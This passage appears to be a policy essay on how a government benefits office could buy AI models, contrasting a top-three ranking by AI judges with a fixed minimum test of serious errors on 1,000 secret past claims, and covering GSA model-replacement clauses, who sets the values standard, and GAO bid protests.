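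Even without V-mini, the gap between U and V is too small to justify excluding one of them. If the published ratings are exactly right and each has an independent standard error of 10 points, V would score higher than U in about one in three repeats of the test. Confidence intervals would show this uncertainty, as they do for universities and schools, but they have no effect under a rule that admits exactly three models.

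### The same tender with a minimum standard

The office could instead test for the harm it most wants to avoid. It would take 1,000 old claims for which it knows the correct decision, keep them secret, and run each system on them the way its staff would use it. It would then count serious errors, such as advising a refusal when the claimant was entitled to money.

If the office won't accept a true error rate of 2% or more, it can allow at most 12 errors in 1,000 cases, because a system with a true rate of 2% would make 12 or fewer less than 5% of the time. T, V, W, X and Z pass, with between 5 and 11 errors. U fails with 14, Y with 24 and S with 31. S came first for kindness, but too many of its letters to claimants are wrong.

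The office could still use the ranking to compare the five remaining bids, giving it 5 points out of 100 and most of the rest to price and quality of service. If the highest-rated bidder gets all 5 points, the lowest gets none and the others get a proportionate share, V-mini's arrival would raise V's score by about 0.6 of a point. That is small enough to tolerate, although it could change the result of a very close contest. Neither V-mini nor a change of constitution would affect who passes the minimum standard.

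A fixed standard can also give the wrong result. A system with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail this test by chance about one time in five. Testing 3,000 cases and allowing at most 47 errors would cut that risk to well under 1%, with the same protection against bad systems. The office would also have to justify the 2% limit. It could defensibly base the limit on its own staff's error rate, since a stricter one could leave claimants with slower decisions that are no more accurate.

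All eight systems might fail, and a top-three rule would not alert the office to this. A purchasing rule should let the office buy nothing in that case, or use the best system only for work where errors do little harm.

The fixed test is also easier to repeat when a supplier replaces its model during the contract. GSA's clause requires the supplier to use reasonable efforts to provide the old and new models together for at least 30 days for a major change and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the model, the supplier only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and try to provide the successor as soon as possible. The office can run its 1,000 cases on the new model during a 15- or 30-day overlap, but to update a peer-derived rating, the evaluator would have to run new comparisons with other models, some of which might no longer exist. Zava notes, for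 example, that Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring one Claude model on November 30, 2026.

### Who should write the constitution

The president currently has the most influence over which values federal agencies ask for in a model. An elected official has a better claim to make such choices than a developer, but a new president could change them, and models that had ranked well would then drop in the ranking without having changed. Agency officials know more about their own work, but they could choose a constitution that favours a supplier they already like.

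Developers are the worst candidates to set the standard. According to Frazier and Reddie, Anthropic's constitution aims to give Claude a wise and virtuous character, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit directions and a hierarchy of instructions. A buyer that adopted either document as its standard would be asking every other supplier to imitate a competitor's product design.

The law already settles much of what the benefits office should require of a model. Claimants are entitled to a correct decision and to equal treatment. These duties belong in the minimum standard, so that no panel or ranking can trade them against a pleasant tone. The constitution should cover what the law leaves open, such as how firmly to warn a claimant about a deadline or how much doubt to express. A panel drawn by lot, including people who have claimed benefits, seems a good way to decide these questions.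 The office should publish the resulting constitution before any model enters and keep it fixed until it awards the contract. Otherwise, it could choose a constitution that favors the bidder it prefers.

### How a losing bidder could contest a score

Losing bidders for federal contracts can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress. In GAO's *TechSur Solutions, LLC* (2026), for example, a small Virginia company challenged a purchasing agreement with another firm. GAO checks whether the agency followed its announced criteria and whether its judgment was reasonable, but doesn't normally redo the evaluation. Bidders who object to the criteria must usually do so before the deadline for bids.

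That timing is awkward for a peer-derived score because U's developer might not object to a kindness constitution or to eight AI judges until it saw V-mini's votes. By then, the agency could reply that it had followed its published method exactly. To prevent this, the tender would have to name the judges, their versions and their developers in advance, and state what happens if a related model enters late.

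If U's protest succeeded, removing V-mini would put U back in third place and push V out, giving V's developer its own reason to protest. Under the fixed standard, U could win without taking another model's place. It made 14 serious errors and the limit was 12, so it would only have to show that the office had marked two correct decisions as wrong. A reviewer could check those decisions against benefits law, but there is no comparable reference for a bidder who thinks a judge undervalued its model's kindness.

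Secrecy about testing makes any bid protest harder. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026), the first draft of the GSA clause would have let the government benchmark models without disclosing its methods. Agencies have a good reason to hide test questions before the test, but much less reason to hide them afterwards from a losing bidder's lawyers, who could be under an order not to share them. Replacing the disclosed questions would cost the agency money, but the supplier needs to see how its model was marked to get any errors corrected.

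Suppliers also need some protection after they win a contract. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ended a contract for cause. The power to suspend a model at any time is useful if the model starts giving claimants dangerous advice, but it would be a harsh response to a fall from third to fourth in the ranking, which could happen because another company had released a better model.
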